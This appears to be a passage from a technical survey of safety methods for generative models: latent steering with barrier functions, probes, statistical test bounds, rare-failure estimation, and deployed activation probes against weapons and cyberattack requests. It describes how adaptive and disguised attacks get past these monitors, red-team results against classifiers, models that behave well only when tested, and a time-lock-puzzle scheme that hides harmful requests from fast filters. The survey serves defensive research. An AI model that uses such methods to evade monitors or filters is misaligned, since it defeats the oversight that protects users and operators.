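Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the adaptive attack's success rate but roughly doubles the share of harmless requests the model refuses. At α = 1, the attack rarely succeeds, but the model refuses three quarters of harmless requests and loses much of its general knowledge.

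The score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, has already halved at α = 0.01, although Tran and colleagues describe performance as maintained. The barrier itself may not be the cause, since the score is the same at a tenth of that strength, and SaP and two fixed-direction steering methods also lowered it to between 12.4 and 13.1. A more likely cause is something the four methods share, perhaps in how they modify the running model.

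The trade-off differs greatly between models, so a developer can't carry a good setting over from one to another. On Llama2-7B, raising α to 1 did comparatively little harm. Over-refusal was 49 percent, compared with 42 percent for the undefended model, and the MMLU score fell by about two points. On Ministral-8B, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increased over-refusal from 21 to 68 percent and cut the GSM8K score from 62.6 to 10.3.

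Over-refusal also makes it harder to tell whether barriers generalise across kinds of harm. In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 risk categories, such as fraud, copyright and hate speech, and tested them on 1,120 new prompts from all the categories. Without steering, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.8 percent of the prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 percent on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9 percent.

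Surprisingly, a barrier trained on copyright prevented most harm of other kinds. Harmful requests may have features in common, or the steering may have made the model refuse, or write nonsense, more often in general. The experiment used α = 1, the value at which the HarmBench barriers made the same model refuse 77 percent of harmless prompts. The results for the 14 categories include no measure of refusal or ability, so they can't rule out the second explanation.

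The merged barrier raises the same doubt. This experiment used κ = 0.01, and with 14 barriers (ln K)/κ is about 264, so B is roughly the average barrier value minus 264. Unless the barriers take values in the hundreds, B is far below zero even when most of them indicate no danger, and each correction is very large. With κ = 1 the offset is 2.6, and 4.3 percent of answers were harmful. Tran and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that the small κ takes a broader set of categories into account, but the larger corrections could also produce it.

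### Choosing tokens within a budget

The method of Ji and colleagues uses the hidden states, without changing them, to predict where a response is heading, and constrains which tokens the model may choose. Since its budget applies to the cost of the text itself, the method doesn't rely on the assumption that a safe hidden state leads to safe text. However, its almost-sure theorem requires other assumptions.

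One assumption is that some map from texts to latent states preserves both the costs and the way one state leads to the next, so two texts with different costs can't share a latent state. A single layer's vector might well violate this, much as the robot encoders in the last section lost safety-relevant details. Ji and colleagues instead use the vectors that the model stores for every token at every layer, together with its current output. Two different texts are very unlikely to match on all of these, so the assumption is plausible.

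The theorem also requires that the penalised cost be bounded and not jump upwards in the limit as the latent state varies, and that the transitions between states be continuous. An infinite penalty isn't bounded, so the proof uses a finite penalty n for exceeding the budget and lets n grow without limit.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the optimal rule has a finite average cost. Adding a chosen token to a text has only one possible result, so all the randomness comes from the rule that chooses the tokens. The theorem is therefore close to a statement about search. If at least one response stays within the budget, and every response that exceeds it has infinite cost, then a perfect search for the lowest-cost response returns one within the budget. For most prompts, a polite refusal would probably stay within the budget, so a suitable response usually exists, and the difficulty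 is in finding it.

InferenceGuard samples a limited number of continuations, so if all of them are harmful, it has no safe one to choose. Ji and colleagues try to reduce this risk by discouraging tokens that appeared in failed attempts, but they don't bound the number of samples needed. The method also relies on a learned cost model to measure whether a response stays within a safety budget, and on a critic that predicts whether a response will end within that budget and how good it will be. The critic learned from five responses per training prompt. In the tests the budget was 10 for each response, so a response with a total cost of 9.9 counts as safe whatever it contains.

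### Exact control of a probe

The corrections themselves don't have to be approximate. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, use a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state x the probability that the text has some unwanted property:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x)).

If the estimate is above a limit q, the program adds the shift

θ = [ln(q/(1 − q)) − w · x] · w / ‖w‖².

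Suppose w · x is 2, so the probe gives an 88 percent chance of toxic text, and the limit is 1 percent. Then w · x has to fall to −4.6, and the shift lowers it by exactly the 6.6 required. One step always suffices because the boundary is flat. Cheng and Amo Alonso repeat the correction at every layer after the eighth. They tested three models on controlling toxicity, sentiment and the language of the text, and the probe scores fell in the chosen range for every model and task.

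Premise 3 therefore holds here apart from rounding, but it is still unclear whether this makes the text safe. Cheng and Amo Alonso say it would if the probe were right at every hidden state the model can reach, including the unusual states that steering creates, and if training learned the probe perfectly. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. Their probes were about 90 percent accurate for toxicity and 80 percent for sentiment. Lowering the limit steadily reduced toxic and negative text, but even extreme limits didn't eliminate either.

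The gap is easy to see in the language task, because anyone can tell whether a text is in Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained probes on English and Spanish sentences from news, travel guides and books, and used them to make the models continue English prompts in Spanish. They tested 100 prompts from each of three sources not used in training. The table shows the average probability that the output was Spanish, according to a separate language classifier.

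| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Parliamentary proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The formula puts every corrected state inside the allowed region whatever the prompt, so the same guarantee about hidden states held in all twelve cases. Two of the models almost always wrote in Spanish as intended, but the third, Gemma-2-2B, often wrote in French, Portuguese or another Romance language. Its probe was trained only on English and Spanish, and a direction that separates those two may not separate Spanish from French. The probe can therefore classify states that lead to French text as Spanish, which puts them in its false-safe set.

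Steering also worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property. Models given an English prompt sometimes produced several more English tokens before they switched to Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that the method is better at keeping a model out of an undesirable region than at bringing it back. However, an attacker's prompt may put the model in such a region before generation starts.

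## What a finite number of samples can cover

None of the methods described so far has a proof for all five premises, so developers also test the finished system and count its failures. A test directly covers only the samples it includes. Extending the result to other prompts, latents and random draws requires a further argument, which depends on where the samples came from.

### Tests without a failure

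Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A system with a failure rate above the limit could still pass the test, but less than one time in 20.

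| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Unsafe outputs per billion at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 37 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The first row applies to BarrierSteer's clean result against standard attacks on Gemma-2-9B, if each of the 80 test behaviours counts as one trial. Nine attack methods targeted each behaviour, for a total of 720 attempts. If these were all independent, the limit would fall to 0.4 percent, but they probably aren't, because a barrier that detects a request in one wording will often detect it in another. The second row applies to the 100 clean Push-T episodes from Gadginmath and colleagues. That count alone is compatible with a violation rate of one in 34 episodes.

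A test with a few failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is about 4.7/n with one failure in n trials and about 6.3/n with two.

The calculation assumes that the developer settled on the system before testing it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 80 prompts each, and every version has a true failure rate of 3.7 percent. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one version has no failures, and reporting only that version would make it look safer than it is. The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5 percent error allowance among the versions. With seven versions, the number of steering strengths Tran and colleagues tried, the limit after a test with no failures rises from 3/n to 4.9/n.

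The judge of the outputs can also make mistakes. If it misses half of all unsafe outputs at random, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, no number of clean trials limits how often that kind occurs.

### Deployment at scale

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. This is a strong result for most machines, but language models run far more often. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At a rate of one in a million, a billion generations produce about a thousand unsafe outputs.

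*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer. This produces one harmful answer a day on average. The paper's formula uses that average as the probability of at least one harmful answer in a day, but the probability is 63 percent, because some days have several harmful answers and others have none.

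A developer might want a 95 percent chance of no unsafe output in N future generations. The failure rate then has to be below 0.051/N, and showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 58N trials with no unsafe output, far more than the number of generations in deployment. A billion generations would require 58 billion trials. A robot that will perform a task 1,000 times would require 58,000, which may be practical in a simulator.

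### Calibrating a critic's threshold

Samples can also help a developer choose the score at which a critic accepts an output. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee that holds for any critic, however poor. To limit how often a critic b accepts unsafe outputs, the developer

1. collects n unsafe examples that the critic did not see in training,
2. scores them with b and sorts the scores from highest to lowest,
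3. sets the threshold τ at the kth highest score, and
4. accepts a new output only if its score is above τ.

Now suppose a new unsafe output comes from the same source as the n examples. Its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The critic accepts it only if it ranks among the top k, so

P(accepted | unsafe) ≤ k/(n + 1).

With 99 unsafe examples, k = 5 gives a limit of 5 percent and k = 1 gives a limit of 1 percent. A critic that assigned scores at random would meet the same limits, but at k = 1 it would also reject about 99 percent of safe outputs. Calibration therefore limits how often unsafe outputs are accepted, while the quality of the critic determines how many safe outputs are rejected to meet that limit.

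The proof assumes that the n examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from a fixed source satisfy this assumption. Prompts collected in January may not be exchangeable with prompts from June, because users may have started asking for different things.

Unless the critic rejects everything, k is at least 1, so n unsafe calibration examples can't certify an error rate below 1/(n + 1). Certifying a limit of one in a million would take 999,999 such examples, and nobody has that many for rare kinds of harm.

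Even the 1/(n + 1) limit is an average over possible calibration sets. A particular set of 99 examples might include none of the unsafe outputs that the critic scores highly, and the threshold would then be too low. When k = 1, the chance that the true error rate exceeds x is at most (1 − x)ⁿ, the probability of n trials without a failure when each fails with probability x. With 99 examples, a developer who wants 95 percent confidence in the threshold in use can therefore claim only that the error rate is at most about 3 percent.

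Robotics researchers have used conformal calibration in latent safety filters to limit false alarms, as in UNISafe, and prediction errors, as in Cao and Bansal's filter. They have not used it to limit accidents directly, so a robot can still have an accident while either limit holds.

### Covering the space itself

A different argument uses samples to prove something about every point in a region. It needs a limit on how fast the critic's score can change. A function b is Lipschitz with constant L if

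|b(z) − b(z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

for any two points, so its slope is never steeper than L. Suppose that every point of a region lies within a distance r of some sample, and that every sample scores at least L·r. For any point z whose nearest sample is zᵢ,

b(z) ≥ b(zᵢ) − L · ‖z − zᵢ‖ ≥ L·r − L·r = 0.

The critic therefore accepts the whole region, including the points that nobody tested.

In the toy plane, this method can replace the interval proof for the square where both coordinates lie between −0.8 and 0.8. The slope of h in the square is at most 5.83. A grid with 0.1 spacing has 289 points, and every point of the square lies within 0.071 of one of them. The required margin is therefore 5.83 × 0.071, or about 0.41. The lowest value of h on the grid is 0.44, so the proof succeeds. A grid with 0.2 spacing has 81 points but needs a margin of about 0.82, so the proof fails even though the square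 is safe.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, used this argument to prove that a learned barrier function is valid throughout a region. They assume that the designer knows the machine's equations of motion and the true safe set, and has recordings of an expert operating the machine safely. The region consists of all points close to a recorded state and must lie inside the true safe set. The barrier function must be negative at sample points in a thin layer around the region, so the designer doesn't need recordings of accidents.

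The learned function h must be clearly positive at the inner recorded states and clearly negative in the layer. At every recorded state, the expert's action must also satisfy the barrier condition by a margin. If the samples are close enough together, given how steeply the functions in these conditions can change, all three properties also hold between the samples. There is then always an action that keeps the machine in the certified set.

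Robey and colleagues checked these conditions for a system with two coordinates. The margin was 0.1 at the inner recorded states, and the samples lay within about 0.017 of every point there, so the slope of h near those states could be at most 6. In the layer, the margin was 0.3 and the samples lay within about 0.033 of every point, so the slope could be at most 9. The certified set was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of 0.4.

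The slope check used the length of the gradient at each sample. The theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere in the sample's neighbourhood, which can be higher, so the check isn't quite a proof. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) gives the same covering argument for another kind of learned barrier function.

Larger margins can increase the number of samples needed. If h must fall from 0.1 at a safe sample to −0.3 at a nearby unsafe one, its slope has to be steep, and a steeper slope requires denser sampling. Robey and colleagues leave a buffer between the safe and unsafe samples, which allows a gentler slope but makes the certified set smaller.

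Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives a quick upper bound, but usually a loose one. If each layer of a five-layer network can stretch distances by a factor of 3, the bound is 243, even if the slope of the whole network never exceeds 10. A proof that relied on this bound would need samples about 24 times closer together than necessary.

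The method also depends on knowing the true safe set. If a harm critic replaced h, dense samples would prove only that the critic accepts the whole region, including any unsafe points in it. Ruling out unsafe points would require a reliable judgement at each sample and a limit on how quickly actual harmfulness can change between nearby points. There is little reason to expect such a limit for text, where adding the word "not" can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one.

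The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge. Cells with sides of 0.1 divide a unit square into 100 parts and a ten-dimensional unit cube into 10¹⁰. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 numbers, so the same division gives 10¹⁶³⁸⁴ cells. The distance from the centre of a cell to its corner also grows. It is 0.05·√d in d dimensions, which is 0.07 in the plane and 6.4 in Stable Diffusion's latent space. Even with a sample at the centre of every cell, the critic would need a margin of 6.4L.

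Samples have to cover only the states a system can reach. Robey and colleagues point out that expert recordings concentrate on a small part of the space. If a generator's states stay close to a low-dimensional surface, the number of samples needed depends mainly on the dimension of that surface. But a correction that follows the critic's gradient can push a state off the surface, away from the samples.

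### How steering changes the distribution

BarrierSteer trains its critics on hidden states that the model produced without steering. During steered generation, each correction can change the next token and, through it, every later hidden state. Testing the critics on unsteered states therefore measures their accuracy on a distribution that the model may leave after the first correction.

How much this matters depends on how strongly steering concentrates states in places that were rare before. Let P be the distribution of the calibration data and Q the distribution under steering. If Q is never more than w times as dense as P, then

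Q(error) ≤ w · P(error).

Suppose 0.1 percent of the calibration states lie in a narrow band near the critic's boundary, and steering moves 20 percent of all states into that band. Then w is at least 200. If the critic were wrong about every state in the band and right about all others, its error rate would be 0.1 percent on the calibration data and 20 percent under steering.

Some corrections have no finite w. Projection in the toy plane moves 8 percent of draws onto the rim of the disc, where an ordinary draw has zero probability of landing. A test on ordinary draws would therefore never include any of the points where those corrected draws land.

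Developers can avoid the problem by testing the complete system with steering switched on. BarrierSteer's attack tests do this by counting harmful answers from the steered model. The result applies only to the settings tested, because a different threshold or steering strength produces different states. If a developer calibrates a threshold on steered outputs, the new threshold changes the steering, so they have to collect new outputs to check it.

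World models have a similar problem when they learn from their own predictions. Nakamura and colleagues recorded their simulated car for up to 100 steps at a time, but they let the world model predict only 25 steps before restarting it from a real recorded observation. Longer predictions could have drifted too far from the training data. At 0.05 seconds per step, the critic learned from imagined sequences that lasted 1.25 seconds.

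### Inputs that someone chooses

Even when the complete system is tested, the result depends on how the test prompts are generated. On Gemma-2-9B, BarrierSteer let through none of the standard attacks but 53 percent of the adaptive ones. The standard test would give an upper limit of 3.7 percent at 95 percent confidence, and that limit would hold for prompts that the standard methods generate. The adaptive attack searches for prompts that cause failures, so its prompts come from a different distribution.

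An attacker can also search far more efficiently than a random test. Suppose one prompt in a billion always produces a harmful answer. A test with three million random prompts would miss every such prompt 99.7 percent of the time. An attacker who can measure whether each change to a prompt brings the model closer to a harmful answer may find one in a few thousand attempts, and can then publish it for anyone to use.

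In principle, an average over a wide enough distribution can also cover the worst case. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss this idea for models that behave well only when they recognise a test. The tester would construct a distribution that gives at least a small probability to every input the model could meet in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophe under that distribution. Wu and Hilton note that a catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model could not cause one by accident.

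Ruling out every failure by random testing requires a very precise bound on the failure probability. Suppose the model always picks the most probable token, so that each prompt has one answer, and every prompt has a probability of at least c. If the total probability of failure is below c, no prompt can fail, because a single failing prompt would contribute at least c. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. If all are equally likely, c is 10⁻⁴⁷, and a random test would need about 3 × 10⁴⁷ trials without a failure.

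### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Random sampling can't distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because any practical test will probably find no failures in either case. Several methods are meant to estimate such rates indirectly.

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. It draws samples from a proposal distribution q, which produces failures more often than the original distribution p, and uses the identity

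P(failure) = average over x from q of [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x),

where F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under p and 1 in 2 under q. Among 500 samples from q, about 250 will be harmful. Each of these counts as 0.0002 of a failure, so the average is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had drawn 500 samples from p instead, there would have been a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer at all.

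Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. To show why one answer per prompt isn't enough, they first gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any jailbreak, and compared the single greedy answer to each request with 10,000 randomly sampled ones. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

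| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

An automated judge labelled the answers, and with so many answers per request, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge wrongly flags answers less often than this, at least for that model.

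Angell and colleagues created the proposal distribution by steering each model's hidden states towards harmful answers, much as BarrierSteer steers them away. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead changes the model's weights to make failures more common.

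An importance-sampling estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every harmful answer that p can. But it will usually be too low if q rarely produces some of them. Estimates for one prompt also don't carry over to others. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs instead of rare answers. They estimated how often a random prompt makes a given token the top choice of a small language model with one, two or four layers. They used about 4.3 billion random prompts to measure the tokens' true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

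One of their methods works even if it finds no prompt that triggers the token. It records the vectors that the model computes just before the output layer and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

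Importance sampling did best, followed by this method and then random sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search for failures, because a search can be hopeless even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but we can estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the output as random.

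Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, showed that the ranking of the methods depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities, which a real user wouldn't know, to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering prompt and returned zero. The method that combines vector parts avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

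Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If one in ten vectors comes close to producing the token, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on for eight levels, the probability is 10⁻⁸. At each level, the program discards the vectors that fall short and generates new ones near those that remain. The results were more accurate on average than the older method's but varied more from token to token. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, the older method did better because it mostly overestimated. For a safety test, an estimate ten times too high may be more useful than one ten times too low.

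Both studies tested single tokens and prompts made of independently chosen tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They note that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and that the behaviour people worry about involves long texts or plans.

Jones and colleagues forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a given harmful behaviour. A few prompts have much higher probabilities than the rest, and these top values grow with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) approximately follows a power law in n. They fit this law to the ten highest values in the test and extrapolate to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

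Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. If Q is this probability threshold, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, one prompt in 100,000 will have a probability above 1.7 percent, and one in a million will have a probability above 6.5 percent. A test with 1,000 prompts might therefore produce no harmful answer and still provide evidence of risk in deployment.

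Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. To save computation, they ran most of the tests on the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is lower than the probability of getting a harmful answer of any kind.

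These forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. They also suggest using the method to monitor a running system by making new estimates from the prompts users send. Regular updates could track gradual changes in those prompts, but a new kind of attack could succeed before any of its prompts appear in the data.

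## Compared with checking the finished output

A developer who has a critic can leave the generator unchanged, run the critic on each finished output and discard the ones it rejects. Rejection sampling draws new outputs until one passes. Latent constraints are worth using only if they improve on this much simpler method.

### Drawing again until an output passes

Rejection sampling divides each passing output's original probability by the share of all outputs that pass the check. Passing outputs therefore keep their relative odds, as latents do under certified guidance. Barrier methods don't preserve these odds, because their corrected samples tend to gather at the edge of the safe set. The check doesn't need gradients, so it can be a formula, a simulator or a person.

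Checking the finished output relies on only the first of the five premises, that the critic correctly identifies what is safe, provided the check has no bugs. Because the check applies to the output itself, nobody has to show that the sampling path stays in a marked set, that the corrections are accurate or that safe latents decode to safe outputs. The check also runs every time, whatever the prompt.

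Rejection sampling checks each finished path, so it draws from exactly the set of latents whose outputs meet the specification, without having to identify that set. Giacomarra and colleagues, who call this the maximal satisfying set, consider it generally infeasible to identify, so their certified guidance is limited to smaller boxes inside it. They call rejection sampling highly inefficient, but they mean waiting for a latent to land in the certified boxes, which may hold almost none of the probability.

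In the obstacle task, 9 percent of the unguided diffusion model's paths were satisfactory, so finding a satisfactory path takes about 11 attempts on average. A planner that needs a 99 percent chance of finding one has to allow for 49 attempts. With certified boxes, the first draw always succeeds.

Unlimited retries are dangerous when the critic makes mistakes. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt for which only one output in 1,000 is safe, and the critic passes 1 percent of unsafe outputs and 99 percent of safe ones. About 1.1 percent of outputs then pass, and 91 percent of those are unsafe, so a system that retries until something passes will usually return an unsafe output. If the system instead refuses after five failed attempts, it returns an unsafe output about 5 percent of the time.

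### Low pass rates and short deadlines

Resampling is impractical when almost no outputs pass the check. If one image in a million has the required window and each image takes a second to generate, the average wait is more than eleven days. Steering can reach these rare outputs because it uses the constraint to direct every step of generation.

When more outputs pass, the choice depends on cost. If an ordinary sample costs c and a steered one costs c′ and passes with probability P′, steering is cheaper on average when

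c′/P′ < c/P.

In the Push-T robot task of Gadginmath and colleagues, corrections raised the time per sample from 47 to 63 milliseconds. If 9 percent of ordinary samples passed the check, steering would produce a passing sample up to eight times as fast as resampling. If more than 75 percent passed, resampling would be faster even if every steered sample passed.

A robot also has to act by a deadline, and it can't undo a movement. The Push-T control loop runs ten times a second, which leaves time for two ordinary samples or one corrected sample. Gadginmath and colleagues also ran a faster sampler that took 4.6 milliseconds, so a program could draw and check about 21 of its samples in the same time. The faster sampler broke the smoothness limit 19 times per episode, up from 14, and earned a slightly lower reward. They didn't test it with resampling. Resampling might work well if the violations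 are scattered at random, but if the model nearly always turns sharply in a certain situation, all 21 samples could fail. The robot would then need a fallback action, and stopping isn't always safe, for example when a drone is in the air.

### Activation probes in deployed language models

Chatbots face a similar problem because they display an answer while they are still writing it. The provider could hold the answer back until a classifier has checked all of it, but users would have to wait. An activation probe, a classifier on the hidden states like the one in LiSeCo, can check the text as it appears. The model has already calculated those states, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with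 about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Their probe, developed at Anthropic, looks for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like BarrierSteer, it learns from exchanges that each have a single label, but it handles the harmless opening of a harmful exchange differently. It averages its raw scores over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, then weights each position's contribution to the training loss in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where τ = 1. If the average is −4 in the opening and 4 in the harmful part, an opening position counts about 1/3,000 as much as a harmful one. The probe can therefore learn to score the opening as harmless without a large penalty.

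In the complete system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, itself a language model. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The system needed about one fortieth of the computation of running a single large classifier on every exchange.

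The hidden states also seem to contain information that a text classifier misses. On recorded attacks, two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's. Combining the probe with a text classifier also worked better than using either alone. However, an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the larger classifier.

People paid to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack obtained detailed answers to all eight. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of the systems they evaluated, but too few vulnerabilities were found to establish that ranking. Anthropic's previous system had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and at that rate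 198,000 independent attempts would find at most one about 12 percent of the time. The questions and payments also changed between tests, which makes the comparison uneven. Experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find attacks that worked across the questions on an earlier two-stage version.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They found a probe can fail badly on prompts much longer than its training examples. If a probe averages its score over every token, 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 900,000 hardly change the result. Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves this but causes many false alarms. The probe they selected averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. The table compares these designs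 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. The disguised attacks in the table are requests that another model hid in stories.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
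| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues also used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to the language model. The combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but the researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse of Claude in real time, as part of its response to the model's growing cybersecurity abilities.

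These systems use the latent space to detect harm, and they stop the answer instead of correcting it. Cunningham and colleagues mention feeding the classifier's signals into the sampling process as future work. None of these results is a proof about the text users receive. In the tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, but a user may already have read the harmful part by then. They note that this way of counting may underestimate the attack success rate.

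### Steering first and checking last

A system can also use both approaches, as Gadginmath and colleagues suggested for their blurred window, by steering roughly in latent space and then correcting the pixels. The latent stage would let the model build a suitable room around the window. In the pixel stage, if a pixel's colour differs from the reference by an amount d greater than the tolerance of about 0.07, multiplying the difference by 0.07/d brings the pixel just within tolerance. The better the latent stage works, the smaller these corrections are and the less likely they are to leave a seam.

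A harm classifier provides no such formula for repairing an output, so the last stage has to be a check:

1. Generate an output with latent steering.
2. Run the critic on the finished output, and release it if it passes.
3. Otherwise try again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. If every attempt fails, return a fixed refusal message.

Every output is then either the refusal message or something the critic accepts. This holds for every prompt and random draw, and doesn't depend on any theorem about the sampling path. Steering affects only how many attempts the system needs and how useful the results are.

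The final check should use a different critic from the one that guides the steering. If the same critic is used for both, the check catches corrections that fell short but accepts every unsafe output that steering led the critic to label safe. A second critic can catch some of these if it makes different mistakes. The weaker agreement between Anthropic's probe and the text classifiers suggests that a hidden-state critic for steering and a text critic for checking would be a sensible pair, although Cunningham and colleagues didn't test steering.

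A program that always returns the refusal message meets the same guarantee, as does one whose critic rejects every output. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that the system is useful, so a developer also has to report how often it refuses harmless requests. Steering could help most by reducing those refusals. In the Push-T task, it removed every violation without reducing the average reward, so the robot kept working instead of stopping. The evidence for language models is less encouraging, because BarrierSteer at its strongest setting made Qwen2-1.5B refuse most harmless prompts.

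### Computational limits on filtering

Some harmful requests may be impossible for any fast filter to recognise. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter works. The filter must accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it can't simply reject everything. It must also run much faster than the model, since speed is usually the reason for having a separate filter.

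The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product n. To find the solution, the solver squares a number r t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. A solver who doesn't know the primes is assumed to need all t squarings in sequence, so extra computers don't help. With primes 7 and 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings end at 16. Someone who knows the primes can instead divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes far too large for anyone to find from n.

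An attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random numbers, so the attacker substitutes them for the random numbers a text generator uses to choose its words. The resulting text reads like an innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

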